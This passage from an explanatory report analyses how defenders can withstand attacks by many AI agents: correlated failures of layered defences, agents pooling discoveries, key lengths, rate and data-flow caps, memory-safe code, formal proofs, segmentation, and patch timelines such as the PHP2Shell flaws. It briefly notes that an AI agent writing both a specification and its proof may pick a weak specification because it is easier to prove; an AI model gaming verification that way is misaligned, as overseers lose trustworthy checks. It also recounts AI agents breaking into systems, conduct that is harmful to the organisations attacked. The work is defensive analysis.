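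Comparing models two at a time can also miss the risk that they all fail together. If three layers each let through half of all attacks, and every pair lets through a quarter, as independence predicts, the three together could still let through anything from none of the attacks to a quarter of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails. In Chen's test of 67 models from 21 providers, all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

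Mixing suppliers may help less than choosing accurate models. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families to check true-or-false claims, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the models' judgements were read another way. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting groups of programs written by different models achieved 43 to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% for groups written by a single model.

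None of these experiments tested models that watch a network for intruders, so their numbers are a poor basis for predicting how many attacks a real set of detectors would miss. The test questions were not written to fool every model at once, as an attacker's messages might be, so real detectors could well fail together more often than the tested models did.

### Attackers' shared blind spots

Attackers who run many copies of one model have the same problem. In the earlier example, 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each had a 63% chance of at least one success. But the same 1% average could come from a 10% chance that the model recognises the target's weakness at all and, if it does, a 10% chance that each copy succeeds. Then 100 copies have only a 10% chance of getting in, about the same as ten or eleven independent attempts, and using 10,000 copies would not improve it.

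Reports of flaws in the Linux operating system show that AI searches overlap. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), the developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the Linux security list was receiving 5 to 10 reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. He said that, for the first time, the list was getting duplicate reports from different people every day. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, on the "enormous duplication" that results when people use the same tools. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now says that people should treat any flaw they found with AI as public, since several researchers often find the same flaw on the same day. Nobody has published the share of reports that are duplicates, so these accounts can't be used to estimate how many independent searches a thousand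 agents would amount to.

An attacker can get more variety by mixing models. Five models with unrelated blind spots would raise the 10% chance in the example to 41%, though the results of Kim and colleagues suggest the real gain would be smaller. Changing the instructions probably helps less, because the choice of model mattered much more than the wording of the prompt in the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues.

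### What changes when agents pool discoveries

Attackers can make up for some of this lack of variety by sharing their successes. Lohn's model leaves out such sharing, and multiplying the layers' failure rates is no longer correct when it happens. For 15 layers that each stop 95% of attempts, multiplying gives a single attempt about one chance in 33 billion billion of getting through them all, but agents that share every success need only about 300 attempts, as in the earlier example. The agents that reached OpenAI's research computers in July 2026 built on one another's work in this way.

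Pooling is most useful to agents with different abilities. If every copy of a model gets stuck at the same layer, the copies can't help each other past it. But if one model can break the first six of ten layers and another can break the last five, they can reach the target together even though neither could alone. A defender should therefore not rely on a weakness in one popular model, because an attacker needs only one other model without it.

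Pooling also makes shared flaws more dangerous. In the example of the 2% flaw, all the agents can use the flaw once any one of the 10,000 attempts reveals it.

### Counting the layers that remain

A defender can start checking for shared failures by listing everything each layer depends on, including the accounts that can change or disable it, the software and AI models it runs on, its passwords and keys, and any supplier with remote access. The table shows part of such a list for an imaginary company with six layers.

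| Layer | Account that can disable it | What makes its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Domain administrator | AI model A |
| Login with a second proof of identity | Domain administrator | Fixed rules |
| Security software on each computer | Domain administrator | AI model A |
| Network monitor | Domain administrator | AI model A |
| Firewall in front of the servers | Separate firewall account | Fixed rules |
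| Limit on large file transfers | Separate storage account | Fixed rules |

For each cause, the defender then crosses out every layer it would defeat. An attacker with the domain administrator account faces only two of the company's six layers, the firewall and the transfer limit, so the company should use n = 2 in Lohn's formulas for that case. An attack that fools model A faces three layers.

The next step is to remove the dependencies whose failure would defeat the most layers. Littlewood and Strigini describe three approaches. Separation keeps layers apart, such as by giving the network monitor its own administrator account outside the company's directory. Forced diversity means building layers in different ways, such as replacing model A in the monitor with fixed rules. Tailored diversity means choosing each layer for its strength against the attacks that the others are most likely to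 miss. If the company makes both changes to its monitor, three layers remain after the theft of the administrator account and four after an attack that fools model A.

These changes give staff more products to learn and update, and a new product that needs administrator rights over every machine may create a bigger danger than the one it removes. Some dependencies will also be missing from the list, so the defender should add an allowance for unknown shared flaws, like the 2% in the example, to any calculated risk. Once the risk from independent failures is well below that allowance, money would do more good spent on looking for shared causes than on adding layers.

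A single cause can ruin a defence even if it defeats only a minority of the layers. In a defence with 25 layers that each let through 43% of attempts, one stolen account that disables ten layers raises the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds from 0.07% to 96%. A defender who cannot rule out such a theft needs to start with 35 layers, so that 25 remain if it happens.

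## Building protections that do not depend on the number of attackers

Ten spare layers of defense cost money, and each one still lets through a share of the attacks that reach it. An email filter that misses one malicious message in 1,000 will miss about 1,000 in a million. Some protections don't weaken as the number of attackers grows. If a cash machine keeps a stolen card after three wrong PINs, the thief gets three guesses at 10,000 possible numbers, so the chance of success is 0.03%, even if a million agents help.

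If a defender allows K guesses in total at a secret with M equally likely values, the chance of a correct guess is at most K/M, no matter how many attackers there are.

### Keys too long to guess

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and digital signatures use keys to prove who sent a message. Cryptographers measure the strength of both by how much computation it takes to break them, regardless of who does it. NIST rates an algorithm at S bits of strength if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations.

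A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion. A billion agents each trying a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so 20 more bits cancel out a millionfold increase in attackers. A blockade whose layers each let through 43% of attempts would need about 16 more layers to offset the same increase.

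This protection lasts only while guessing is the best attack. A skilled attacker may find a mistake in the code that implements the encryption, which a patch can fix. Anthropic's Mythos model found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. A flaw in the mathematics is worse because everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos agents found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 operations to 2^38. Without it, an attacker would have needed about 67 million times as many computers to break that version in the same time. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had yet put the scheme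 into use.

The second target was AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer. Mythos sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice, and it does not work on the full cipher.

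On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

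Three days earlier, the American agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had written that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a slower or narrower one. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as confirming that the discovery is new and valid. He does not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

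Without the details, outsiders can't calculate how much protection remains. The table shows how the remaining protection depends on the size of a weakness, again assuming each agent does a trillion operations a second.

| Remaining strength of a 128-bit algorithm | Time for a thousand agents | Time for a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits (no weakness) | 11 million billion years | 11 billion years |
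| 108 bits | 10 billion years | 10,000 years |
| 88 bits | 9,800 years | 3.6 days |
| 68 bits | 3.4 days | 0.3 seconds |

An algorithm that lost 20 bits of security would still protect data from as many agents as anyone could run, but one that lost 60 bits would not protect it from a modest number of them.

### Replacing weak algorithms

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the American government has moved its own deadline from 2035 to 2030. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

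Replacing the rest will be harder. The NSA has told operators of national security systems to list the algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of which are common on websites. A security executive quoted by Otto expects infrastructure operators with little money or staff to have the most difficulty. Replacement also does not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can later decrypt.

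The new algorithms might have weaknesses too. In November 2026, Anthropic published a separate attack on the type of mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, finds that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions of these standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the old algorithms with much less effort.

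CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine two algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It recommends designing systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm quickly. These measures take extra engineering and computing, but they protect against a single mathematical discovery that would otherwise defeat every system at once.

Even perfect encryption does not protect data from an intruder who controls a computer that holds the key, so defenders also need other limits on what intruders can do.

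### Limits on guesses and approvals

Account lockouts limit guesses at a password, as Storm-0940 found in October 2026. But most count wrong guesses separately for each account, so an attacker can evade them by spreading guesses over many accounts.

Suppose a company locks an account after five wrong passwords, and 1% of its 10,000 employees use the same common password. An attacker who tries that password once on every account gets into about 100 of them without locking any. A cap on wrong guesses across the whole company would stop this, but it would also let the attacker lock out all 10,000 employees. Banning common passwords avoids this problem, but employees will forget their passwords more often.

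For some actions, a defender can require a person to press a button on a separate device. Software alone can't press the button, so no number of agents can take the action by themselves. They can still try to trick the person, or send requests all night until someone approves one to make them stop. The device should show exactly what the person is approving, and the system should limit how often it requests approval. Each approval takes someone's time, so this method suits rare and dangerous actions, such as deleting backups, better than work that happens hundreds of times a day.

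### Limits on data flow

A one-way link, or data diode, connects two networks with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. A power station can use one to send readings to its head office without letting anyone send commands back through it. A secret network can use one in the opposite direction, so that files can enter but nothing can leave through the link.

The physical barrier is the same for one agent and for a million, but it covers only that connection. An inward link can carry a malicious file, and a technician who plugs in a laptop or memory stick creates another route. One-way links are also awkward to use, because the sender gets no confirmation that data arrived and programs that expect a reply don't work across them.

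An AI company that sells access to its models has to let answers out, so it cannot put a one-way link between the model and its customers. It can cap the flow of outgoing data instead. At 1 megabyte a second, a terabyte takes 11.6 days to leave, however many agents are inside, because they all share the same exit. A cap set for each account is much weaker:

| What the attacker takes | One cap of 1 MB a second for the whole site | The same cap per account, with 1,000 stolen accounts |
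|---|---|---|
| A password | Almost no time | Almost no time |
| A gigabyte of emails | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| A terabyte of model weights | 11.6 days | 17 minutes |

Extra routes have a similar effect, since a second internet connection, a cloud storage service or an employee's phone may each give the attacker another exit. The cap therefore needs to be enforced by equipment that all outgoing data must pass through and that an intruder cannot reconfigure.

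A cap on transfer speed gives staff more time to notice a theft, but an attacker who goes unnoticed still gets everything. A cap on the total amount transferred is stronger. At 10 gigabytes a month, stealing a terabyte would take more than eight years. Attackers can shorten that by compressing the files or taking only the most valuable ones, and neither kind of cap protects small secrets such as passwords and encryption keys. Caps also obstruct legitimate users with large files. A nightly one-terabyte backup could not get through a 1-megabyte cap, so the company would need a separate route for it, with its own restrictions.

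### Languages that prevent memory errors

Limits on guesses do not stop an attacker who uses a software flaw to skip the login. Many serious flaws are errors in how programs use memory. A program written in C or C++, for example, can write past the end of the space it has reserved for an image and overwrite the data next to it. An attacker who designs the image carefully may be able to take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent nearly all of these errors by rejecting the faulty code before it runs or stopping the program when the error occurs.

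*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android operating system for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. That share could also fall because other flaws became more common, so the number of memory vulnerabilities per line of code is more informative. Google had found about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++ over the years. It had found one in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million.

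A single case is a small sample, so chance may have kept the count low. But even if the true average for that much code were 5.6 flaws, Rust would have about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times fewer than C and C++. A more serious doubt is that much of the Rust code is recent, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Agents that search it thoroughly may find more.

The one flaw was in software that decodes images, and Google fixed it before any public release. Rust lets programmers bypass some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which an operating system needs for tasks such as controlling hardware. The flaw was in one of these sections, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust. A second protection in Android would have crashed the program before an attacker could exploit the flaw.

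A program of a million lines contains about 1,000 memory flaws at the older density, so a larger group of agents will usually find more of them. About four in five programs of that size would contain none at the newer density, and adding agents to search those programs would not turn up any.

Google's experience suggests that writing new code in Rust need not take more work than writing it in C++. Its developers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes, and they undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Rewriting old code takes much more work. Vander Stoep expects C and C++ to persist, and devices that no longer receive updates will keep their old code. Memory-safe languages also can't prevent a missing permission check, a default password or a stolen key, and agents in 2026 often succeeded by exploiting such weaknesses.

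### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification can rule out a wider range of mistakes. Engineers write a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A program called a proof checker confirms each step. Testing covers only the inputs that someone has tried, and more attackers can try more inputs. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, no input can make the program break its specification.

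A well-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps the programs on a computer separate from one another. Its developers proved that the C code matches the specification and enforces this separation. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) puts the work at about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C. At that rate, a proof for Android's 5 million lines of Rust would take about 10,000 person-years.

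Tests of compilers, the programs that translate code into a form that computers can run, suggest that proofs hold up well against large numbers of attempts to find errors. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by testing them with randomly generated code. They also used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a proof for most of its stages, and found errors only in the parts that the proof did not cover.

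DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested a similar approach against human attackers in the 2010s, in a programme called HACMS. Engineers rebuilt the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter around seL4. During a flight in February 2017, testers attacked the computer with malicious camera software and a virus from a memory stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

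Most of the helicopter's software had not been proven correct, so the engineers relied on seL4 to stop a failure in the camera software from spreading to the flight controls. This method takes less work because they only had to prove the small part that keeps the other parts separate. But the trial tested only a few attacks designed by people, so it provides little evidence about whether the protection would withstand agents that could spend months looking for a mistaken assumption.

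A proof can fail to protect a system if its specification or assumptions are wrong. In 2017, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs. The causes included incomplete specifications and errors in the unproved code that connected the verified parts to the outside world. The proofs for seL4 also assume that the hardware works as its makers describe, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the processor can bypass seL4's protections even if the proofs are correct.

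AI is reducing the labour that proofs require. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) finds that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and that it is increasingly routine for specialists to have a computer check their results. Proofs about large existing programs remain harder. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lists one AI system that proved 48% of a sample of 100 theorems and another that proved 33% of about 11,900. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what is now possible.

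However, the usual test problems leave out concurrency, in which several tasks run at the same time, and detailed reasoning about the memory those tasks share. These are two of the hardest parts of real software, and most operating systems and busy web servers depend on both. Newer benchmarks are closer to practical work. *Vero* (2026) covers whole software projects, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) covers fixes for real reported problems.

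As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the main place for mistakes. If a specification requires that nobody can read a file without permission but does not mention backup copies, a program could meet it and still leak every file through the backups. An AI agent that writes both the specification and the proof may also choose a weak specification because it is easier to prove. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that machine-checked proofs depend heavily on the statement of the theorem, which human experts often need to check. Verification therefore still requires expert review, along with the computing power to run the strongest models.

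### Limiting what one foothold yields

Attackers will still get into some computers, so a defender also needs to limit how far they can go from there. Segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks unneeded traffic between them. Marcus Hutchins of MalwareTech notes that most computers on a company network rarely need to contact each other directly, so a firewall can block most of that traffic.

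Suppose a company has 1,000 computers in 50 segments of 20, separated by firewalls. If the firewalls hold, an attacker with one foothold can reach 20 computers instead of 1,000, however many agents share that foothold. An attacker with ten footholds in different segments could reach 200. A large group of attackers can still reach more computers by breaking into more segments, but it has to do much more work for the same result.

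Narrow permissions limit accounts in a similar way. Each person or program gets only the access its work requires, a rule known as least privilege. Some of the PaperCut takeovers were possible because the print software ran under a domain administrator account. If the account had had fewer permissions, the same break-in would probably have given the agents control of the print server and little else.

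Stolen passwords can undo both measures. After some kinds of remote login, Windows keeps a scrambled form of the user's password in memory, and many systems accept it in place of the password itself. If support staff log in to an employee's computer with a domain administrator account, an intruder on that computer may be able to take over the whole network. Marcus Hutchins recommends never using domain administrator accounts on employees' computers. He also recommends the Windows features Credential Guard, which moves stored login secrets to a protected area outside the main operating system, and LAPS, which gives each machine a different local administrator password. If agents steal one of these local passwords and share it with the group, it opens only the machine it came from.

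Passkeys and hardware security keys leave nothing useful for a fake website to steal. Each holds a secret that never leaves the device. When the user logs in, the device signs a fresh challenge tied to the site's address, so a signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one. If one phishing email in 1,000 gets someone to type in a password, a million emails will collect about 1,000 passwords, but none will work if staff can log in only with security keys. Agents could still take over a session after the user logs in, or persuade a help desk to register a new key, so the company also has to protect its recovery process.

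These measures use existing technology, but they take a lot of work. Staff have to find out which machines and programs need to communicate, and a wrong firewall rule can stop a business from operating. Changing a password may disconnect a service that nobody knew was using it, and employees lose security keys. Marcus Hutchins argues that executives often see this work as slow, expensive and disruptive, and buy monitoring products instead.

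### Equipment that owners cannot upgrade

Old systems can't use many of these protections. A factory controller or hospital scanner may stay in use for decades, with too little computing power for new cryptography and no support for security keys. Its maker may have gone out of business or lost the source code, so nobody can rewrite the software or prove that it is secure.

The owner can put a newer device, called a gateway, in front of the old system to handle encryption and logins, and block every other connection to the old system. If the old system only needs to send out readings, a one-way link is safer. Similarly, the Little Bird engineers kept some of the helicopter's existing software but ran it in a compartment that seL4 separated from the rest.

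A gateway adds cost and creates a single point of failure, because an attacker who gets through it reaches the old system with all its flaws. Because of that risk, and because the gateway is much smaller than the system behind it, it is one of the best places to use a memory-safe language or a formal proof. Defenders still have to find and repair flaws one by one in the large amount of software that is too important to switch off and too expensive to replace.

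## Finding and repairing flaws before they are used

Much of the software that organisations will run for the next few years already exists and has flaws that nobody has found yet. If a defender finds one first, someone has to check it, report it to the software's maker, write and release a patch, and install it on every affected machine. Until a machine is patched, an attacker who knows about the flaw can still break into it. AI has sped up some of these steps much more than others.

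| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Searching a large program, which can take an expert weeks or months | Little, if the searcher can pay for computing power |
| Checking and reporting it | Writing a test that reproduces the problem | Experts decide whether the flaw is real and how serious it is |
| Writing the patch | Drafting a repair | Maintainers make sure that the repair breaks nothing else |
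| Releasing the patch | Little so far | Distributors package it for each operating system |
| Installing the patch | Listing the machines that need it | Testing, approval and downtime |

Installing a fix can take years. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because a program on it depends on something older than the iPhone. He argues that defenders, unlike attackers, have to wait for approvals and budgets.

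### How fast attackers move

Researchers often measure attackers' speed by the time to exploit, the interval between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw. Mandiant's *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) examined 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023. Attackers exploited 97 of them before a patch existed. The average time to exploit was five days, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019, so attackers were speeding up before AI agents could do much of the work.

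That average leaves out 15 extreme cases, and including them raises it to 47 days. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers used, and most published flaws have no known attacks. The average is therefore a poor guide to how soon someone will attack a particular new flaw.

Defenders are often slow to repair flaws. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar equipment, and that the median repair took 32 days.

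A patch can help attackers because the changed lines show where the flaw was. Attackers can then work out what input would trigger it and practise on their own copy of the software. The PaperCut agents turned a patch into a break-in in under four hours. In Heelan's experiment with QuickJS, one of the two models wrote a working exploit in all six scenarios, although QuickJS is a much easier target than a modern browser.

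In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, Ezra and Zhang (2026) argue that the skilled work of writing exploits used to hold attackers back, and that AI has made that work easy. They quote Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who makes the same point about turning patches into exploits. Their companion article, *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (2026), adds that patching did not get faster. Both articles come from the newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and the second presents six business opportunities in the gap between exploit and patch. The firm therefore has an interest in that gap looking permanent.

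The evidence supports the claim about exploits better than the claim about patches. Some software makers now write and release patches much faster than they did a year ago, but installing them takes longer. A company that takes 32 days to install a patch gains little if its supplier wrote it in one day instead of ten.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language is known. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Every version of PHP from the past decade had at least one of them.

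The maintainers had come across one of the flaws two years earlier, in 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs while repairing something else (Constantin, *A structural failure*, 2026). Nobody found a practical way to exploit it, so clearer problems took priority. The security team drafted several repairs, but one broke existing programs, another gave attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus, and the repair stalled for months.

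In August and September 2026, three groups reported the same underlying flaw in the PHP programming language, along with working attacks. *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) takes its dates from the PHP Foundation and the researchers. The security firm Calif reported the flaw on 11 August, 12 days after starting an audit. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found it on 19 August with help from two leading AI models, and within two days had an attack that worked on two popular website programs. OpenAI also found it independently.

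The maintainers then spent about ten weeks preparing and distributing patches. They gave the largest web hosts advance access so that most servers could be protected before the flaws became public. But details began to leak the day before the release. The timeline below combines Constantin's account with Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) and records from two networks of decoy servers, OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

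| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers circulate online without technical details |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake and deletes it, but copies spread |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys record their first attempt |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon starts to see more attempts, probably from several attackers |
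| 21 October, about 14:00 | The maintainers release the patches |
| Within 45 minutes | Cloudflare counts tens of thousands of attempts |
| Within two hours | Cloudflare counts hundreds of thousands |
| 28 October, 05:14 | GreyNoise sees the first successful attack on one of its decoys |

Amazon does not know how the first attacker learned of the flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Amazon also could not tell whether the attempts before the release would have worked on real servers, so the attackers had an early start but may not have had a reliable exploit.

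The attacks caused little damage relative to their number. By 28 October, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts and confirmed only two successes, both from one address. Many decoys can only record attacks, so these figures do not give a success rate. But *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 real firewalls in attacks that spanned four countries.

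Whittaker credits the lack of mass break-ins to the advance warning given to large hosts and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Everyone else had to act after the flaws became public. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. French public bodies, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could update. PHP 8.1 and earlier versions will get no official patch.

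Keeping a flaw secret for ten weeks is also riskier than it used to be. Three groups of defenders found the same flaw within weeks of each other, and attackers with similar models could have found it too. A shorter period of secrecy would reduce that risk but leave less time to make sure the patch doesn't break millions of websites.

### What AI does for repair

DARPA tested fully automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. Systems built by seven teams had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11. DARPA reported that producing a patch took 45 minutes on average and that the average cost per task was about $152.

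The $152 is far less than expert labour would cost, though it leaves out what the teams spent building their systems. The organisers could also judge each patch with tests they had prepared, whereas a real maintainer has to worry about users who rely on the program in ways no test covers. That difficulty delayed the PHP repair for much longer than 45 minutes.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published some of the best figures on using AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to find bugs and sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks, which included 22 security flaws. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in a single release, Firefox 150, after searching with Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

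Claude Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Mozilla later classed 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. This does not support the earlier suggestion in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* that many may be minor, which was based on the official notice having only about 40 entries and crediting Claude with three. One entry can cover many flaws, which probably explains the difference. Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

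Mozilla could do this because it has paid engineers who know the code, and because Firefox normally updates itself. Few software projects have both.

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can repair important software, has had more trouble with repairs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use and which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May 2026, the serious flaws in those projects had reached these stages:

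| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports were sent without a human check because certain maintainers asked to receive them directly. For flaws of all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives figures of 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 confirmed patches (about 6% of reports).

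In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier finds the low number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without giving details. He also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, which is evidence that Mythos is better, though Mozilla had also gained experience between the two searches.

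Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for some of the missing patches. Maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, many of the reports were recent, and some projects patch flaws without announcing it. The 14% of serious reports that had led to patches by May will therefore understate the final share. Outsiders had to wait months for a newer figure, because Anthropic did not update its public list of disclosures from 22 May until about the start of September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the search.

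Companies have repaired flaws in their own code faster. Anthropic says business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept each repair.

### The load on volunteer maintainers

A serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. If a project's volunteers can repair two serious flaws a month and receive 20 reports in one week, they will need ten months to repair them all. Fourteen will still be open when the customary 90-day disclosure period ends.

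False reports use up the same people's time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that, only months earlier, open-source projects mostly knew AI-generated reports as "unwanted slop". Anyone could quickly produce a plausible report, but a maintainer needed much longer to show that it was wrong. The reports that Mozilla receives have improved, but other projects still get many bad ones. David writes that, between 1 July and late October, PHP's maintainers published 15 genuine flaws and received more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

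Even a good search makes more work for maintainers. When experts checked reports of serious flaws for Anthropic, about 9% turned out to be false, so passing them on unchecked would have wasted some of the maintainers' time. People who search with AI can take over some of the work by reproducing each flaw, looking for earlier reports of it and sending a tested patch, but the maintainers still have to decide which of the patch's side effects are acceptable.

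More money would also help. Whittaker says that the PHP Foundation gets more reports than before but has about the same number of contributors, and that large technology companies use PHP without paying their share. The Foundation blames both its decision process and its lack of resources for the delay over the 2024 flaw, though more staff might not have settled the disagreement about it.

### Whether flaws run out

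Finding and repairing flaws protects users in the long run only if it leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined reported flaws in four operating systems and found no clear sign that discoveries slowed as the software aged. If a program has so many flaws that repairing one hardly reduces the number left, the main effect of a patch may be to reveal a flaw that attackers would otherwise have missed.

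Suppose 100,000 computers run a flawed program, and 20% of them will still lack the patch when attackers have used it to work out how to exploit the flaw. Publishing the patch then exposes 20,000 computers. Withholding it exposes an average of 5,000 if attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw by themselves, and 50,000 if they have a 50% chance. In this simple case, publishing is safer when the chance that attackers will find the flaw by themselves is greater than the share of computers that will be patched too late.

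Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced the flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security, through 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the reported flaws, 62% were already in the code when the period began. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less often over time. But the decline was slow, and half of the old flaws survived at least 2.6 years.

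The two results are compatible. Ozment and Schechter separated old code from new. A count for a whole product mixes the two, so new flaws can hide the removal of old ones. OpenBSD's developers were also unusually thorough, so other software may improve more slowly.

Rescorla's case for silence depends on attackers being unlikely to find the same flaw, and AI weakens it by making that more likely. The three reports about PHP and the daily duplicates on the Linux security list suggest that separate searches of popular software now often find the same flaws. AI also makes it more dangerous to install patches late, since attackers can use a patch to exploit the flaw it fixes within hours. But as more agents search the same program, the chance that one of them finds a given flaw approaches 100%, while the share of computers without the patch usually stays well below that. Repairing flaws in popular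 software is therefore usually better than leaving them alone.

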